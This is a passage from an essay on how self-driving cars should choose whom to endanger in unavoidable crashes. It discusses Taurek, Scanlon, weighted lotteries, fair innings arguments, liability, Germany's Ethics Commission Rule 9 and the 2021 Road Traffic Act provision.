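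The usual reason for saving the five is that five deaths are worse than one. Taurek asked, "Worse for whom?" It is worse for each of the five if they die, but it is worse for David if he does. Nobody suffers five deaths, just as nobody in a crowd of people with mild headaches has a migraine. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, Taurek would save five rather than one because together they are worth five times as much to him. He thought it a mistake to care about people in this way, because a person's death matters chiefly for what that person loses. He would still toss the coin with fifty people on one side. Sanders, discussing Taurek's argument, considers one person against ten billion.

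Elizabeth Anscombe had made a related point in a 1967 note, *Who is Wronged?*. As Taurek summarises it, if you gave the drug to the one patient, none of the five could complain that you had wronged him.

Taurek also argued from friendship. Many people think you may give the drug to David instead of the five if he is your friend. But if any impartial person had a duty to save the five, it is hard to see how liking David could release you from it. An army doctor with five dying soldiers could not give their medicine to a foreign friend. Taurek concluded that either you may not save your friend or nobody has a duty to save the five.

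Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, examined a related step in Taurek's reasoning. Suppose we can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. Taurek thought that the second stranger could permissibly keep his arm if the choice were his, and that our duty must be the same as his. It would follow that we have no duty to save the life. Parfit asked whether there could be a difference between us and him, and there does seem to be one, since he would be giving up his own arm and we would give up nothing. A carmaker is in our position, and it would be alarming if its cars were free to kill one person to save another person's arm.

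Parfit argued that equal concern for each person supports saving the greater number, because if each person counts for one, more people count for more. This is attractive, but Taurek could reply that he does count each person, by giving each the same chance of being saved.

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to answer him without adding up welfare across people. They start with one person on each side and assume that the two claims balance, so a coin toss is fair. If two more people join the left side and you still toss a coin, you act exactly as you would have without them. Scanlon holds that a principle is wrong if some individual could reasonably reject it, and he thought that an added person could reject the principle of still tossing a coin because it gives his life no weight. On this argument, the one person at the roadside balances one of the three ahead, and the other two break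 the tie.

Taurek's defenders can say that the coin flip does give the added people something, an even chance of surviving. Michael Otsuka objected to Scanlon that an added person's claim breaks the tie only when combined with the claim of the person already on his side, since by himself he has no more to lose than the person opposite. If that is right, Scanlon's argument relies on the group's combined claim, although he wanted only individuals' objections to count.

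In 2006, Nien-hê Hsieh, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman argued instead that equality is a reason to save the larger group. They thought that when people have equal claims, we should come as close as we can to an equal division, and saving most of them is closer than saving one. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same amount. For our four people, it is 0.75 if only the one survives and 0.25 if the three do. But the result depends on the measure, because the variance, which measures spread, is the same in both cases.

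The tie-breaking argument seems to me the best one for the crash, because it explains why the extra two people should matter without treating anyone's life as worth less. However, it explains only cases where everyone faces the same harm, and real cars compare risks. Suppose staying on course gives each of three people a 20 per cent chance of death, while swerving gives one person a 50 per cent chance. Expected deaths are 0.6 for staying and 0.5 for swerving, so a car that minimised expected deaths would swerve. But the person at the side has a stronger claim than any of the three, so there is no tie to break. A carmaker who wants the car to swerve needs an argument for adding risks together, which Taurek rejected.

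### Lotteries that favour the larger group

Some philosophers want the number of people in each group to affect everyone's chances without determining who lives. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, denies that we have to choose between the view that numbers matter and the view that equal chances do. Someone who accepted both could toss a coin to decide between saving 100 people and saving 101, but save fifty people rather than one without tossing a coin. A programmer would then have to decide at what ratio the car should stop tossing coins.

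The weighted lottery avoids a sharp cut-off. Jens Timmermann gave it an individualist form in *The individualist lottery* (2004). In this case, a wheel would have an equal sector for each of the four people. You spin it and save the person it picks, along with anyone else you can save in the same way. If it picks one of the three people ahead, the car swerves and all three live. Each of the three therefore has a 3/4 chance of survival, since three of the four sectors save them all, though the method involves no comparison of groups.

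The wheel answers part of the complaint about ignoring the added people. With one person on each side, the left side's chance is 1/2. It rises to 2/3 with a second person there and 3/4 with a third, so every arrival makes a difference. In general, if n people are on one side and one is on the other, the expected number of deaths is

[n/(n + 1)] · 1 + [1/(n + 1)] · n = 2n/(n + 1)

When a group faces one person, the wheel leads to fewer than 2 deaths on average, however large the group. With fifty people against one, the average is about 1.96 deaths with the wheel and 25.5 with the coin. But the one person has only a 1 in 51 chance of surviving, and if that person does survive, the other fifty die.

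*Spinning the Wheel or Tossing a Coin?* (Huseby 2011) argues that the individualist lottery is implausible if we consider only the reasons for it that do not appeal to better outcomes, and that people who reject such appeals should toss a coin rather than hold the lottery, if they must do either. This is a serious objection to Timmermann. The person at the roadside has a smaller chance of surviving than the others only because the others are in a group, so it is hard to maintain that the lottery is a way to respect individuals without regard to numbers.

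In a proposal made specifically for cars, Scharding (2020) also tries to avoid deciding by numbers alone. *Recognize Everyone's Interests*, an article in *Business Ethics Quarterly*, compares four algorithms: kill fewer people, protect passengers, show equal concern for survival, and recognise everyone's interests. Scharding argues that killing a smaller group on the basis of numbers alone disregards the humanity of the people in it, and defends the fourth algorithm, which will probably kill fewer people but does not decide by numbers alone.

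Timmermann's wheel would fit that description, since the person at the side keeps a real chance, but it is less clear that this shows him more respect. If the car hits him after a spin that was three to one against him, he might reasonably ask why he did not get an even chance. If the carmaker answers that there were three people ahead, then the decision still depends in large part on how many people are in each group.

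### Does the car wrong the person at the side?

Taurek and Anscombe were writing about rescues, but a car that hits someone harms him rather than failing to rescue him. None of the five patients had a right to your drug, whereas everyone on a road has a right not to be run over. Whichever way the car goes, the people it hits therefore have a complaint that Anscombe's patients lacked. For a Kantian, it therefore matters whether the car may swerve at all.

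Pauline Kleingeld's *A Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem* (2020) focuses on the ban on using people merely as means. On her account, you use someone merely as a means if you use him for your end without making it a matter of principle to do so only if he consents. This explains her view that the bystander at the switch does not use the one man.

The loop case is harder for this view. The side track curves back to the five people, and only the one man's body stops the trolley from reaching them. Kleingeld argues that a bystander who diverts the trolley there need not be using him merely as a means either, because that depends on how the bystander reasons, and the physical role of his body does not settle it.

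This removes one objection to swerving but does not give the car a duty to swerve. It also gives programmers a reason for caution. Suppose the software counted a collision with a cyclist as useful because the impact would slow the car before it reached a crowd. The car would then be using the cyclist's body, much like the fat man's, to protect others, which is quite different from steering away from the crowd and hitting the cyclist as a result.

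On Wright's legal analysis, the maker risks liability whichever design it chooses. If its cars swerve, it may be liable for battery or even murder of the person at the side, because courts usually reject necessity as a defence for deliberately killing someone. If its cars stay on course, the families of the three can argue that the design was defective because a reasonable alternative would have killed fewer people. Like Wright's trolley driver, the maker may therefore fall back on minimising harm.

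Wright says the car's software must first work out which legal duties really conflict, and may turn to an ethical principle only if no principle of justice resolves the conflict. Wright also requires a reasonable legal argument for the software's choice. A rule of swerving on Tuesdays would be impartial, but it would fail this requirement because nobody could consent to a law with no rational basis.

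Wright admits that minimising rights violations is a disputable principle of justice, since the one person is wronged whatever the others gain. That admission would be a serious problem for a German legislator, because Germany's highest court has refused to let the state balance lives in this way.

### The hijacked plane

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed an Aviation Security Act that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane if someone was about to use it as a weapon against people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power on 15 February 2006. According to the German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), the court reasoned that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims, because doing so would degrade those sacrificed to mere instruments.

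The Court based this on the right to life and on human dignity, which Article 1 of Germany's constitution declares inviolable. It also rejected the argument that the passengers would die within minutes anyway, because a person's life has the same protection however little of it remains. The ruling depended on the passengers' innocence. The Court did not think that shooting down a plane carrying only the attackers would violate their dignity, since they could avoid it by giving up the attack.

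At first, this seems to count strongly against the fewest-deaths rule. The person at the roadside is as innocent as the passengers and, unlike them, was not about to die. If the state may not save thousands by killing people who are already doomed, it is hard to see how it could order cars to save three by killing someone who was safe.

But the cases differ in a way that Foot would have recognised. The hijackers endangered the people on the ground, and the state could refrain from killing anybody. In our crash, the car endangers all four people and will kill somebody whatever it does. A maker who programs it to stay on course therefore cannot claim to have refrained from killing. This difference weakens the comparison, but the comparison still partly holds because the person at the side can still say that the state has chosen him to die for others.

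The Commission distinguishes the programmer's decision from an official's decision about a hijacked plane because the plane's potential victims are already identifiable. The programmer writes a rule before anyone knows who will be ahead of the car and who will be at the side.

### Agreeing before anyone knows

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving argues that programming cars to minimise the number of victims could be compatible with dignity if it reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure". The programming would then have been in everyone's interest in advance, including those who later die because of it. The Commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers the risk for everyone but harms a few people, and nobody knows beforehand who they will be.

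To apply the argument to our crash, suppose you know that you will be one of the four people but not which one, and that you are equally likely to be any of them. Your chance of survival is 1/4 if the car stays on course, 1/2 if it flips a coin, 5/8 if it uses the weighted lottery and 3/4 if it minimises deaths. You would choose to minimise deaths out of self-interest, without having to believe that three lives are worth more than one.

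Even Taurek accepted this reasoning. He imagined a volcanic island with many people at the north end, a few at the south end, and a Coast Guard captain whose ship is halfway between. It seems absurd for the captain to toss a coin. Taurek explained that the ship doesn't belong to the captain, and everyone on the island has an equal claim to it. If nobody knew where they would be during an eruption, they could all agree to send the ship to the larger group, because this gives each of them the best chance of being rescued.

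A carmaker resembles the captain more than the owner of the drug, because its cars use public roads, impose risks on everybody there, and need the state's permission. Munoz-Dardé, in *The Distribution of Numbers and the Comprehensiveness of Reasons*, asks how numbers could bear on social policy if individuals have no obvious duty to save the larger group, and proposes that the numbers alone are not what matters. An agreement in advance could provide another basis for policy, since it rests on each person's own prospects.

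The Commission does not allow lives to be offset against each other, and it treats every killing by a car as a wrong. It compares a carmaker to the maker of an airbag that kills someone when it inflates improperly. The death is still a wrong, but the company is not liable if it did everything it reasonably could to reduce the danger. Where several people are already in imminent danger, the Commission thinks it may be reasonable to choose the course that would kill the fewest people, but its members could not fully agree and asked for more research. In its published rules, it says only that general programming to reduce injuries "may be justifiable".

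A critic might say that the Commission's position is inconsistent. The car will swerve into the person at the side because three people are ahead, and calling this general programming does not change what happens to him. The best defence is that the makers aim to lower everyone's risk and that no one decided to kill him in particular. But the Aviation Security Act was also a general rule, and Germany passed it before anyone knew who would be on a hijacked plane. Most citizens were probably more likely to be on the ground than on board. If not knowing who the victims will be is enough to justify the cars, it should also have counted strongly in favour of the Act.

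The argument could also justify too much. In 1975 John Harris, who later attacked the Moral Machine, described a "survival lottery" in which doctors kill a randomly chosen healthy person whenever the organs would save two or more patients. The lottery might improve everyone's chance of reaching old age, but the idea horrifies most people, so advance agreement cannot be enough. A defender of the fewest-deaths rule needs something like Foot's or Kleingeld's distinction, so that the agreement covers steering a danger that already threatens everyone but not using a person's body to save others.

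### People who travel alone

Even with that restriction, the Commission's condition is demanding, because people are not equally likely to be in each position. Suppose that throughout their lives a woman cycles to work, nearly always alone on her bicycle, and a man takes the bus, nearly always with other passengers. A car that minimises deaths will protect the bus passengers by redirecting danger toward the cyclist, and she knows this before she leaves home.

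We can measure the difference with the same crash of three against one. Let q be the probability that a particular person, if she is in such a crash at all, is the one on her own. The coin gives her a 1/2 chance of dying whatever her habits. If the car minimises deaths, her chance of dying is simply q. With the weighted lottery it is

(3/4)q + (1/4)(1 − q) = 1/4 + q/2

| Person's habits | q | Risk with a coin | Risk with the weighted lottery | Risk with fewest deaths |
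|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always in a group of three | 0 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Equally likely to be in any of the four positions | 1/4 | 50% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Alone in half of such crashes | 1/2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always alone | 1 | 50% | 75% | 100% |

Compared with the coin, minimising deaths lowers everyone's risk as long as everyone's q is below 1/2, but the reductions are equal only if everyone has the same q. It doubles the cyclist's risk in these crashes. The weighted lottery raises her risk by less, but it also makes anyone whose q is above 1/2 worse off.

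Taurek saw this difficulty forty years before the Commission wrote. He changed his island example so that the majority always lives in the north. The southerners would then know that saving the larger group was a bad policy for them. If they were in a strong enough position, he thought, they would demand a fairer policy, a lower price for their share in the ship, or some compensation. Taurek compared the northerners' policy to giving priority to people with high IQs, which is clearly not equal concern. He considered the reply that losses on one policy might even out against gains on others, but despaired of finding a clear argument in it.

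The vaccination example does not help the cyclist. Compulsory vaccination is easiest to justify when nobody can tell who will react badly, and doctors normally exempt a patient they know is at high risk. The cyclist is more like that patient, and a car has no obvious way to exempt her without giving up the rule.

A rule that counts people could still shift danger toward older people, even if no software estimates their age. A widow who lives by herself, for example, may walk alone more often than a father with two small children. This would not make the rule partial in Gert's sense, because the car would treat her the same way as the father if she had two friends with her, though she might find little comfort in that.

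A defender of the rule can point out that it leaves the cyclist worse off only compared with other ways of programming the same cars. Suppose, with invented figures, that her yearly risk of dying in traffic is 50 in a million with human drivers. With self-driving cars it falls to 10 in a million if they minimise deaths and 9.95 in a million if they toss coins. She is far safer either way, and minimising deaths adds only 0.05 in a million to her risk compared with tossing coins. Other people gain more than she loses, since tossing coins would kill twice as many people in crashes of this kind.

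This is a good reason for her to welcome the cars, but it does not make the before-the-event argument for counting succeed. The coin and the weighted lottery would also lower everyone's risk compared with human driving, so we cannot use that comparison to choose among the rules. Minimising deaths saves more lives than the coin but leaves the cyclist worse off. If she asks why she should accept that, the maker has to offer her compensation or return to Scanlon's argument that the extra people in the other path must make a difference.

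## Can equal worth ever permit treating people differently?

A rule that minimises deaths gives the lone cyclist a lower chance of survival than a coin toss would, but the only fact it uses about her is that she is alone. Many people want the car to take more into account. They can accept that everyone has equal worth and still deny that the car must treat everyone alike, just as a nurse can see the sicker patient first without thinking the other matters less. But they need a fact that justifies different treatment without implying that one life is worth more than another. The strongest candidates are age, physical vulnerability and responsibility for the danger.

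### A fair innings

In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, the philosopher Lin (2016) imagines a car that will kill both an eight-year-old girl and an eighty-year-old grandmother unless it swerves into one of them. He gives the usual reasons for sparing the girl. She has a first love, a career and perhaps a family ahead of her, while the grandmother has had her share of all this and might even offer her own life if someone could ask her. He nevertheless thinks that choosing by age looks as bad as choosing by race, and notes that the IEEE, an association of engineers, commits its members not to discriminate by age. But he reads this commitment as covering cases where age is irrelevant, and people who want to spare the girl think age is relevant here.

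The fair innings argument is meant to show how age could be relevant. Harris, who later attacked the Moral Machine, set it out in *The Value of Life* (1985) for hospitals that cannot treat everyone. The argument takes some span, say seventy years, as a fair share of life. Someone who dies at thirty has missed part of that share, while someone of eighty has had all of it and more. On this view, everyone should have an equal chance of reaching seventy, so a hospital that can save only one of the two should save the person of thirty, because her death would be the greater injustice even though her life isn't worth more.

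The fair innings argument differs from the utilitarian reason for favouring the young. Suppose we can save either one person of fifteen or two people of forty-five, and each would live to seventy if saved. The fifteen-year-old would lose 55 years and the other two 50 between them, so a utilitarian who counted only years would save the fifteen-year-old. Harris finds this invidious. None of the three has had a fair innings, so the fair innings argument gives none of them priority.

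In other cases, the fair innings argument disadvantages old people more than counting remaining years would. Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, concluded that it requires more discrimination against elderly people than efficiency does, because it includes an aversion to unequal lifetimes. If a healthy woman of seventy-five has ten good years left and a sick man of thirty has five, counting years favours her, but the argument favours him because he has not had a fair innings.

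With an age limit of seventy, the argument requires something like a coin toss between a woman of thirty and a man of forty who need the same treatment. She can object that he has already had ten years that she may never get. But a woman of twenty could say the same to her, and accepting the objection each time would turn the argument into a rule of always saving the younger person.

Harris considers the reply that, if most people need seven minutes to run a mile, a runner given four minutes has not had a fairer run than one given three, because neither can finish. He thinks the reply has some force, but that people also value how far they have got in life. He therefore limits the argument to cases where any reasonable person would agree that one candidate is nearing old age and the other is not. A hospital committee might be able to apply this standard, but a programmer needs a specific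 age, and if that age is seventy, the car must spare a man of sixty-nine rather than a woman of seventy-one.

Harris also gives a strong argument on behalf of the old. Each of us stands to lose "the rest of our lives", and we don't know how long that is. If the car killed a woman of eighty who badly wants to go on living, she would lose everything she has left, just as the girl would. Harris imagines a fire in a lecture theatre full of students in their twenties, where rescuers shout "youngest first!" That seems wrong, and he doubts it would seem better if the students' ages ranged from 17 to 55.

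Harris reconciles the two arguments by treating everyone's wish to live as equally important. The girl and the grandmother would both suffer the injustice of losing the rest of their lives, but only the girl would also miss out on a fair innings, so he would save her.

### Taking turns at being old

A Kantian could object that using age to break a tie means choosing by a personal feature, just as choosing by looks would. But everyone who lives long enough will have been both young and old.

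Daniels (1983), in *Justice between Age Groups*, based a theory of fair health care on this fact. He compares two systems. One refuses several expensive life-extending treatments to anyone over seventy and can therefore afford to offer all of them to younger people. The other ignores age, so it can afford only one of the treatments, or has to ration several by lottery. If the system with the age limit lasts, each person benefits from the limit before it can count against them. Daniels therefore says that it operates "within a life and not between lives", even though it looks like a transfer from old people to young people. A prudent person planning her whole life might choose the limit because it improves her chance of reaching old age.

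Some invented numbers show how this could apply to cars. Suppose everyone has a 2 in 100,000 chance, while young, of being in a crash dilemma with an older person, and the same chance, when old, of being in one with a younger person. If cars decide by coin toss, each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this way in youth and the same chance in old age. If cars always spare the young, the chance is zero in youth and 2 in 100,000 in old age. The total risk is the same, but the deaths come later. If a death in youth takes away fifty years of life and a death in old age takes away ten, 100,000 people would lose 60 years in total with the coin toss and 20 with the age rule.

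People who are already old when the rule takes effect only lose by it, and a man of seventy-five would face twice the risk. Daniels considers a similar complaint from elderly patients who cannot get dialysis now and could not have had it when they were young, because it did not exist. He replies that each generation has a better chance of getting the best available treatments when it is young, even if the treatments change, and that a lasting scheme must tolerate some error. This reply barely helps the man of seventy-five, because he had no priority on the roads when he was twenty. The unfairness would last until everyone alive had been under the rule since youth, which would take half a century or more.

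Daniels also thinks an age limit can be fair only as part of a basic institution that covers people throughout their lives, in a society that is otherwise just. He refuses to endorse piecemeal use by individual hospitals or doctors. A single company that programmed its cars to spare the young would be acting much like those hospitals. A national law that covered every car for generations would come closer to meeting his conditions.

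Equality over whole lives may not be enough. Daniels himself imagines a society in which everyone between twenty and thirty works for a bare living, owns nothing and is rewarded later. Everyone goes through this, but the system may still restrict young people's liberty too severely.

Old people can object on similar grounds, and Wagland's *A Fair Innings or a Complete Life* describes two such objections. Geoffrey Cupit holds that people have an equal moral status that others must respect throughout their lives, so a woman of eighty can complain if she counts for less than she did at thirty. Dennis McKerlie thinks that we should sometimes give priority to whoever is worst off now, whatever they have had in the past. Cupit's view applies directly to a crash, but McKerlie's is less useful there because the girl and the grandmother both face death.

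A strict Kantian can agree with Cupit and have the car ignore age. A utilitarian would spare whoever has more good years left, who may not be the younger person. Someone who cares most about fair chances has to decide which chance should be equal. If it is the chance of surviving this crash, the car should choose at random, but if it is the chance of reaching seventy, the car should spare the girl.

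### Why sex and status are different

Daniels points out that people grow old but do not change race or sex, and seldom change class. A rule that spared women would put men at greater risk at every age, with no period of lower risk to make up for it. An executive may become homeless, but a homeless man cannot expect to become an executive. Daniels thinks the people who lost by such a rule might still have a valid complaint even if they agreed to it.

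The fair innings argument is hard to confine to age. In *A “fair innings” between the sexes*, Tsuchiya and Williams (2005) note that women live longer than men in most developed societies. In many statistics, women in the lowest social class live at least as long on average as men in the highest. They conclude that there is a prima facie case that men do not get a fair innings, but leave open whether women's disadvantages in other areas change the overall picture. A car that followed this reasoning would spare men over women, and probably homeless people over executives. Visitors to the Moral Machine preferred to spare women and executives.

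The fair innings argument gives the car no reason to consider sex if we apply it to individuals, as Harris does. A man and a woman who are both forty have lived the same number of years. Sparing him because men die sooner on average would disadvantage her for years that other women have lived.

A utilitarian who counts remaining years cannot so easily dismiss average life expectancies, which suggest that the woman has slightly more to lose. Savulescu and colleagues say that utilitarians would ignore sex insofar as it isn't robustly linked to differences in welfare, but a gap in life expectancy might be such a link.

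### When the same impact is deadlier for one person

Older people are also more likely to die when they are hit. According to the AAA Foundation's *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian’s Risk of Severe Injury or Death*, an American study, a pedestrian of seventy hit at 25 miles per hour has about the same average risk of severe injury or death as one of thirty hit at 35. The exact risks are uncertain, and IIHS, an American road-safety institute, points out that the most recent risk curve for the United States uses crashes from 1994 to 1998. A pedestrian's risk of death reaches 10 per cent at 23 miles per hour on that curve, but at about 35 in German data.

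In a hypothetical case with invented probabilities, a car must hit either a young adult, who would have a 10% chance of dying, or an old person, who would have a 30% chance.

| What the car does | Young adult's risk of death | Old person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hits the young adult | 10% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Tosses a coin | 5% | 15% | 0.20 |
| Uses a lottery that equalises the risks | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.15 |
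| Always hits the old person | 0% | 30% | 0.30 |

A car that minimises expected deaths, and must hit either a young adult or an old person, hits the young adult, who is more likely to survive. This rule gives both lives equal weight, because either death counts as −1 and age affects only the probability of death.

On the strict reading, the car still breaches impartiality, because it would take a different path if the young adult and the old person changed places. But if the car ignores vulnerability and tosses a coin, the old person is three times as likely to die, even though both have the same chance of being hit.

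Someone who cares about fair chances might therefore want to equalise the risk of death instead. If the car hits the young adult with probability p, the two risks are equal when

0.1p = 0.3(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.75. The car would hit the young adult three times out of four, and each person would have a 7.5 per cent chance of dying. This lottery leads to fewer deaths than the coin but more than always hitting the young adult.

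A utilitarian who counts years of life lost would reach the opposite result from one who counts deaths. Suppose the young adult has fifty years left and the old person ten. With a 0.1 chance of death, hitting the young adult has an expected loss of 0.1 × 50 = 5 years. With a 0.3 chance, hitting the old person has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3 years. The car would hit the old person, even though that is three times as likely to kill someone.

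A Kantian could let the car consider how badly a crash would hurt each person, as a way of protecting everyone equally. The Kantian objection to choosing between people by their looks is that it ranks them, and estimating their injuries does not. But using these estimates would mean giving up strict impartiality for something closer to equal concern. A strict Kantian might instead have the car ignore vulnerability, because a fragile body has nothing to do with dignity.

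Letting the car consider vulnerability could also make it respond to traits that almost everyone wants it to ignore. If crash data showed that the same impact killed women more often than men, a car that minimised deaths would steer toward men. A maker could avoid this by having the car consider only how exposed people are, for instance whether they are on foot or inside another car. Exposure depends on the situation, so the software would not need to guess anyone's age or sex.

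Vulnerability is much easier to handle when the car has time to slow down. If seventy-year-olds are about as safe at 25 miles per hour as thirty-year-olds are at 35, the car can pass everyone at 25. This lengthens the passengers' trip but doesn't move danger from one pedestrian to another.

### The rider with the helmet

In Lin's best-known example, a car is about to crash with a motorcyclist in the lane on each side, one wearing a helmet and the other not. The helmeted rider is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises expected deaths swerves into her. Lin objects that this penalises her for a responsible decision and might encourage other riders to go without helmets.

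The effect on riders' behaviour would probably be small. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that being hit kills a helmeted rider with probability 0.2 and a bareheaded one with probability 0.5, and that the car chooses at random when the risks are equal. If the other rider wears a helmet, a rider who leaves hers off lowers her risk of death from 0.1 to zero. If the other rider is bareheaded, leaving hers off raises her risk from 0.2 to 0.25. A helmet also protects her in ordinary accidents, which are far more common than crash dilemmas.

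The rule would be unfair even if nobody stopped wearing a helmet. The car would hit the rider because she had protected herself, and spare someone who had not. Lin makes the same complaint about cars programmed to favor hitting a Volvo because its occupants are likely to survive. He compares such software to a targeting algorithm, since the Volvo's owners would bear more risk only because they cared about safety or needed room for a large family.

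A utilitarian could accept hitting the helmeted rider in a single crash but reject the general rule if it discouraged enough people from wearing helmets. A strict Kantian would more likely ignore the helmet, since wearing one has no bearing on a person's dignity. The equal-risk lottery looks less attractive here than it did for the old person, who did not choose to be fragile. With these numbers, a car using the lottery would hit the helmeted rider about 71 per cent of the time. Someone who cares about fair chances might prefer an ordinary coin toss, because the difference in the riders' risks comes from their own choices.

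### Does it matter who created the danger?

Lin mentions that some people would hit the rider without a helmet because he has been reckless. But his recklessness mainly endangers himself, and it did not cause the crash. The argument is better when someone's conduct created the dilemma, as when a man steps out against a red light and the car can avoid him only by hitting a woman on the pavement.

Philosophers call a person liable to harm when something he did makes it fairer for the harm to fall on him than on someone else. If somebody has to be hit, the man who crossed on red has a weaker complaint than the woman. Liability is different from deserving punishment, though, and he does not deserve to die for crossing on red. Kauppinen (2020), in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, argues that people can be liable because they voluntarily did something that foreseeably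 created a risky situation when they had reasonable alternatives.

These conditions exclude many people who break traffic law. A five-year-old who runs after a ball does not foresee the risk, and a woman running from an attacker may have no reasonable alternative. Crossing illegally is only rough evidence of liability, and the car often could not tell whether the person crossing is liable. If the brakes have failed, some responsibility may also lie with whoever built or maintained them.

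Kauppinen applies the idea to the car's users as well. He considers it uncontroversial that people are liable when they create a danger intentionally or recklessly, but he thinks that merely choosing to use a self-driving vehicle also typically makes a person liable to some degree. He concludes that cars should by default place the larger share of the risk on their users rather than on outsiders. Lin likewise suggests that whoever puts the car on a public road may have to bear most of the harm, at least when the alternative is harming a pedestrian or a cyclist.

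But not every passenger meets Kauppinen's conditions. A baby in the back seat did not choose to ride in the car, and a blind man with no bus service may have no reasonable alternative. A passenger might also reply that she exposed other people to less risk by letting the software drive than she would have by driving herself. That is a good reply if the software is safer than she is, but she still exposed them to more risk than if she had stayed at home.

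The maker also has to turn a degree of liability into a number before a car can use it. Suppose hitting a barrier gives the passenger a 12 per cent chance of dying, while swerving gives a pedestrian an 8 per cent chance. The car swerves if both risks count equally, but hits the barrier if the maker counts the passenger's risk at half, or 6 per cent. Liability supports some discount, but it does not determine whether the discount should be half or a tenth.

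A rule about responsibility, unlike a preference for women or executives, depends on what people did. If the man had waited on the pavement and the woman had stepped out on red, the car would have hit her instead. Most adults can avoid the disadvantage by obeying the signal, though this is harder in a neighbourhood with few safe crossings. The rule can therefore treat people differently while being impartial about who they are.

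Giving weight to responsibility can also conflict with the fair innings argument. If a car must hit either a thirty-year-old man who crossed on red or an eighty-year-old woman on the pavement, the fair innings argument would favour saving the man because he has lived fewer years. Wagland criticises the argument for a similar result in medicine, where it would favour a young man who had ruined his own health over an old woman who had looked after hers.

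Savulescu and colleagues explain that utilitarians care only about the consequences of giving priority to people who are not responsible, such as whether it makes road users more careful. Contractualists can also consider what each person deserves. Someone who favors deciding by lottery could still give the man who crossed on red a chance of being saved, but a smaller one than the woman's, perhaps one in four.

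A strict Kantian would insist that a pedestrian who misjudges a traffic light has the same dignity as anyone else, but could still hold him responsible for what he freely chose. Germany's Constitutional Court reasoned this way about hijackers. The pedestrian is much less to blame than a hijacker, though, and may have no time to step back. On Kant's theory of law, a public authority, not a carmaker, would also have to decide how much his mistake should count against him.

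Kauppinen recognises that software may not be able to take every relevant fact about liability into account, and considers this a moral reason to restrict the use of self-driving cars. However, the number of lives the cars save could outweigh this reason.

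## Which governments have adopted an impartial rule?

Germany began requiring self-driving cars to be impartial by law in 2021, and the European Union followed in 2022. Both laws forbid the software to weigh people by their personal characteristics when it has to endanger somebody's life. But neither law settles what a car should do when it must endanger either three people ahead or one at the roadside, so carmakers still have to choose a rule for such cases.

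### Rule 9 of the German Ethics Commission

The German law goes back to twenty rules that the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published in June 2017. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the fourteen-member commission, which included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen.

Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution, in an unavoidable accident. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Finally, it forbids people who help create a mobility risk from sacrificing people who have no part in it.

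The strict ban on personal features covers physical constitution, so a car may not steer away from an old man on the ground that his bones break more easily, even if this would lower the expected number of deaths. The Ethics Commission also included age in the ban, against what many people want. In discussing the rule, the Commission deals mostly with offsetting. It gives no separate reason for treating age like sex and does not reply to the fair innings argument.

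The members reported that they had not fully agreed on when, if ever, a car may sacrifice a smaller group to save a larger one. Kirchmair finds their discussion confusing because each paragraph casts doubt on the one before.

The last sentence of Rule 9 is also hard to apply. The Ethics Commission imagines a car on a hillside road that detects several children playing ahead. It can drive on and risk killing them, or drive off a cliff and kill the person inside. A human driver could decide whether to accept his own death, but in an automated car the programmer decides for him. The members found this troubling even if the programmer's choice was ethically correct, and they held that nobody may oblige a car's user to give up his life for others. Yet if the children count as uninvolved, under Rule 9 the car may not sacrifice them either. The members called the protection of uninvolved people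 the fundamental principle, which suggests that the user should die, but they did not draw that conclusion.

### What the 2021 act forbids

Germany made part of this binding in July 2021 with its Act on Autonomous Driving. The act added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. Paragraph 2, number 2 of that section requires every car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

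- Its design aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it applies no further weighting by personal characteristics.

Under the second condition, the car should hit a parked van rather than a person. The third contains the impartial rule. Kirchmair translates its opening as "unavoidable alternative harm to human life", but the noun translated as "harm" is *Gefährdung*, which means endangerment. This matters because real cars mostly compare risks, so a ban that covered only deaths that were certain would hardly ever apply.

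The provision does not define personal characteristics, but the federal government's bill for the act, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), gives the same examples as Rule 9. A carmaker that programmed its cars to spare a girl rather than her grandmother because of their ages would therefore break German law, even if the program was popular. Status and race are not among the examples, but both are facts about who someone is, so the ban should cover them too.

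The ban applies only when lives are in unavoidable danger. Its wording does not cover a choice between breaking one person's leg and breaking another's. It also may not cover a car that always brakes slightly later for men than for women, since on most trips that car could have avoided endangering anybody. A court might stretch the provision to cover such a car, because all driving puts someone at some risk, but parliament seems to have had emergencies in mind.

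The provision leaves open whether the number of people at risk should count. The third condition does not rule out counting people, since their number is not a personal characteristic. Kirchmair points out that the act contains neither Rule 9's ban on offsetting nor a duty to protect as many people as possible.

The statute's duty to reduce harm seems to favour saving the larger group. But most German legal scholars think the constitution's guarantee of human dignity forbids ever offsetting lives against one another. The 2006 ruling on hijacked planes supports this view. A maker that programs its cars to save the larger group may therefore follow the statute but violate the constitution.

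### Passengers and people outside

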